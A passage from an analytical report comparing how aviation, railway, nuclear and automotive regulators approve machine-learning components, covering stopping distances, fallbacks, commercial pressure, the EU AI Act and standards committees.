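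Aviation regulators also use different methods, even when they grant the same kind of approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA wrote general guidance before approving anything, while the FAA preferred to learn from individual projects. For the network that recommends cruising levels, Collins Aerospace sent the FAA a description of the design, the training data and the test results, and the two then agreed on how Collins could show compliance. Both regulators chose to start with functions whose failure would do little harm.

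The approval regime helps explain the order of events. Waymo could open its service in Phoenix in 2020 and build up a road record while the UN's experts were still drafting the Global Technical Regulation, which took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, so it cannot gather passenger experience that way.

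### What happens when the network fails

Railways and nuclear plants are the strictest of the four industries about learned components, even though both have a safe fallback. A train can brake to a halt, and operators can shut down a reactor, although they must keep cooling it. A taxi can pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. If a safe fallback mattered most, railways and nuclear plants would be the most willing to use learned components, and aviation the least.

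Stopping is less useful to a train than it sounds. Suppose that a regional train travels at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, and brakes at 0.8 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it needs:

```
33.3² / (2*0.8) ≈ 690 metres to stop
```

The driverless taxi in the earlier example needed 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The train's camera must therefore find a person about 33 times as far away, and with the same lens that person would appear about a thirty-third as tall in the picture. A fallback also needs a trigger, so if the network misses the person, the train won't brake.

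CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) proposes an independent controller to deal with such mistakes. When a network judges from images that the track is clear, the controller checks that judgment against rules about the track, such as its gauge and curvature. Safety then depends only on the controller. It would probably notice if the network had mistaken a road for a railway line but, like other such monitors, might miss a small object between the rails.

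Whether a fallback exists explains differences between functions better than differences between industries. Luettig and colleagues studied a network that identifies the lamps connected to an aircraft's electronics. If it detects no lamps in the cabin lighting, there is no safety effect, because the emergency lighting still works. If it detects none in the emergency lighting, they class the failure as hazardous.

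According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA, the European aviation regulator, does not lower the assurance level merely because the network is one part of a larger system. A developer who surrounds a network with conventional equipment as a fallback, to stay under the ceiling, may therefore get less credit for it than expected.

### Whether anything else can do the job

Conventional equipment handles most reactor trips well, but no conventional program recognises pedestrians in camera images as well as a trained network does. This suggests that regulators accept learned components where there is no adequate substitute.

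Driverless metros show that automation alone does not require machine learning. They use communications-based train control, a conventional signalling system built to the usual railway safety standards, as Railway News' *What is EN 50129?* explains. Copenhagen's driverless metro needs no neural network to interpret the scene ahead, because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the track. A road has to stay open to everyone, so a driverless car must recognise whatever is on it.

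Metros fit a narrower version of the explanation, in which the need comes from an open environment, but many regional railway lines do not. These lines have level crossings and long unfenced stretches where conventional automation cannot reliably detect obstacles. The railway committee still has not relaxed its recommendations for them, so need was not enough to change the rules.

"Need" is also imprecise here. A human driver is an adequate substitute for learned perception in both regional trains and cars. Taxi companies lack a conventional way to remove the driver, but whether anyone needs to do that is partly a commercial question.

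The FAA's agreement with Collins also counts against this explanation. The cruising-level network replaced an algorithm that already worked but took a lot of computing. Collins chose a low-stakes function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. An obstacle detector would have met a greater need but been much harder to assess. Need seems to determine what developers propose more than what regulators accept.

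### Commercial and political pressure

Companies invest in driverless cars because they hope to sell rides without paying drivers. The first supplier of a machine-learning system for shutting down reactors could expect no comparable reward. If commercial pressure explains the different rules, they should be loosest where that pressure is strongest, and cars fit this explanation too.

The nuclear industry is under pressure too. Himmelstein (2024), in *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector*, writes that it must embrace AI to stay competitive with other ways of generating electricity. Camacho (2026), in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*, reported that in January 2026 the Trump administration was streamlining the licensing of new reactor designs and the NRC moved to let many of its regulations expire. This pressure is not known to have led to a learned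 component in a protection system. The pressure was for more reactors and faster licences, and developers can achieve both with conventional trip logic.

The Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* says the NRC contradicts itself by calling existing rules sufficient for AI while admitting that it has none specifically for AI. Both statements can be true, because a general requirement for automatic protection applies to any technology. But a developer who wanted to meet that requirement with a neural network would have little idea what evidence to provide.

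But the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track. According to Halldale, it also says that calling a system AI does not justify less control or understanding. Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but many safety engineers share this objection.

### What the EU AI Act changes

The EU AI Act cannot explain why European aircraft, trains and cars have different rules, because it treats all three in much the same way. Section B of its Annex I lists the product laws that cover them, including those on rail interoperability and motor vehicles (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, applies only a few of the Act's provisions directly to high-risk AI in these products. The Act's main requirements for high-risk AI have to come through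 each sector's own law.

The amendments added nearly identical paragraphs to seven articles of the civil aviation law, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under those articles, it must now take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The existing aviation authorities and procedures stay in place.

The amendments made a larger change for machinery, whose makers often use IEC 61508 or standards derived from it. The EU moved machinery from Section A, where the Act's requirements apply directly, to Section B. It also told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

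The Act may cover nuclear plants through Annex III, although they are not in Annex I. The European Commission explains that safety components in the supply of electricity count as high-risk under Annex III. The obligations for such systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amended definition of a safety component covers those meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and those whose failure would endanger them. A network that advised operators during an accident could meet this definition even though it never acted on the plant, but one that only helped the plant run more efficiently normally would not.

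The EU's AI Act prompted EASA's draft rules of November 2025. But *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for those rules, bases them on guidance the agency had already written. EASA published its first guidance three years before the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Act therefore helps to explain why EASA is turning its guidance into rules, but not why it began writing guidance or why it set the limits on machine learning where it did.

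Standards also influenced the timing of the law. The EU originally planned to apply many of the high-risk obligations from August 2026 but postponed them. The amending regulation gives one reason as the late preparation of the standards that companies would use to show compliance.

### Revision cycles and committee members

The age of the current standards does not match how strict they are. In December 2026, DO-178C was 15 years old, the second edition of IEC 61508 was 16, the second edition of ISO 26262 was eight and EN 50716, the railway standard, was three. An old restriction may remain in a rarely revised standard simply because nobody has had an occasion to remove it, but if that explained the differences, railways would have the most accommodating rules, and they do not.

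Railway committees have had several chances to change the mark against machine learning, so a lack of opportunity alone doesn't explain why it remains. In 2023 they replaced EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on trains with a single standard, as Railway News' *EN 50716* (2024) describes. In May 2026 CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) replaced the 2018 edition of EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling systems.

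A committee's aim may matter more than how often it revises a standard. The railway drafters limited their 2026 amendment to "broadly editorial changes", according to CENELEC. A supplier with good evidence for a particular network could not have used that amendment to get the recommendations changed. The joint aviation committee, by contrast, began work in 2019 to make certification possible.

The avionics committee's members also have an interest in succeeding. According to EUROCAE, the chairs come from Airbus and Thales, and the secretary, Zakrzewski, now works for the equipment maker Simmonds Precision Products. Yet the committee's standard goes no higher than DAL C and excludes online learning. That is less permissive than its members' interests would predict, which suggests that membership did not decide the outcome. European standards do not list their drafters, which rules out a direct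 comparison with the railway committee.

The number of regulatory documents is a separate obstacle in the nuclear industry. The 2024 study for the NRC identified 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps. The largest group concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting that people now do by hand, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The study recommended a pilot programme and new guidance on testing for rare events and on fail-safe design in safety systems. In their joint paper, the three nuclear regulators call the speed of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to their industry's "slow and methodical change process", MeriTalk reports. But most of the 71 guides are unrelated to whether a network should trip a reactor, so rewriting them would not settle that question.

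### Did rules follow evidence or demand?

If committees were mainly waiting for technical proof, we would expect them to have changed the rules soon after someone found a better way to verify a neural network. If they were responding to demand, we would expect the changes to have come after developers asked for approval or put products into use.

| Decision | Demand before it | New way to verify the component? |
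|---|---|---|
| NRC accepts on-line sensor monitoring in principle, 2000 | EPRI's request, 1998 | No, but technicians kept calibrating some sensors |
| EASA's first guidance, 2021 | Joint projects with Daedalean, from 2020 or earlier | Solvers for small networks, 2017, but not for large image networks |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | Advisers' call for guidance, 2022 | The same solvers |
| ISO/PAS 8800, 2024 | Public driverless taxis, 2020 | None that could fully verify a pedestrian detector |
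| Railway draft amendment, 2026 | Interest in AI tools, and confusion about the rules for them | No, but people can check the tools' output |

The link to demand is clearest in the FAA's own account. According to Pham's *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (2023), an advisory subcommittee told the agency in spring 2022 that industry needed a published plan for guidance. The FAA hired Pham as its chief adviser on AI that June, began planning the roadmap in January 2023 and started writing it in May. Pham wrote in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024) that the spread of AI applications had "triggered an urgent need" to deal with their safety.

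NASA already had research that developers could use when EASA's guidance appeared. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* matched the guidance to NASA's existing tools and techniques.

Two cases suggest that demand largely decides when a committee starts work. In 2001, when few companies wanted to certify a neural network, Zakrzewski published a way to limit a small network's error, but no aviation regulator issued guidance on machine learning for about twenty years. Carmakers had strong demand and got a specification even though they had no way to fully verify an image network.

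The two causes are not fully independent. Developers wanted image networks in vehicles because the networks had become much better at recognising objects, so a technical advance helped create the demand. But methods for showing that the networks were safe improved more slowly. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN's rules came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true, so demand did not produce rules quickly.

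### Which differences could be technical?

Several of the differences have plausible technical reasons. Trains need more distance to stop than cars, for example, and most reactor trips can be handled by simple conventional methods. The industries also gather evidence from service at very different rates. Driverless taxis encounter pedestrians every day, while a reactor may run for its whole life without the accident that a learned trip function would have to recognise.

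The size of the worst possible accident is also a legitimate reason for different rules, although it is not a property of the network. A taxi crash usually harms a few people, while an airliner crash can kill hundreds. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants to gain early experience from experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, where mistakes would put fewer people at risk.

Other differences cannot be technical. The same car has the same perception problem to solve on similar streets in Europe and America, so if only one region requires approval before sale, the reason is legal. Likewise, a proof that a small frozen network's error stays within a limit is equally valid in an aircraft and a train if the input ranges are the same.

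If a developer had such a proof for a network whose failure would have "major" consequences, the draft avionics standard would offer a route to approval at DAL C. Under FAA guidance, failures of that severity should occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours, and the same rate is the upper limit for a continuous function at SIL 1. The two grades are not equivalent, because the industries assess harm differently. But the railway standard of 2011 advised against AI even at SIL 1, and CENELEC is not currently proposing to relax its provisions. A railway assessor might also have good reason to doubt the train's sensors or the stated range of inputs, but those doubts would concern the train and would not justify advising against the network in general.
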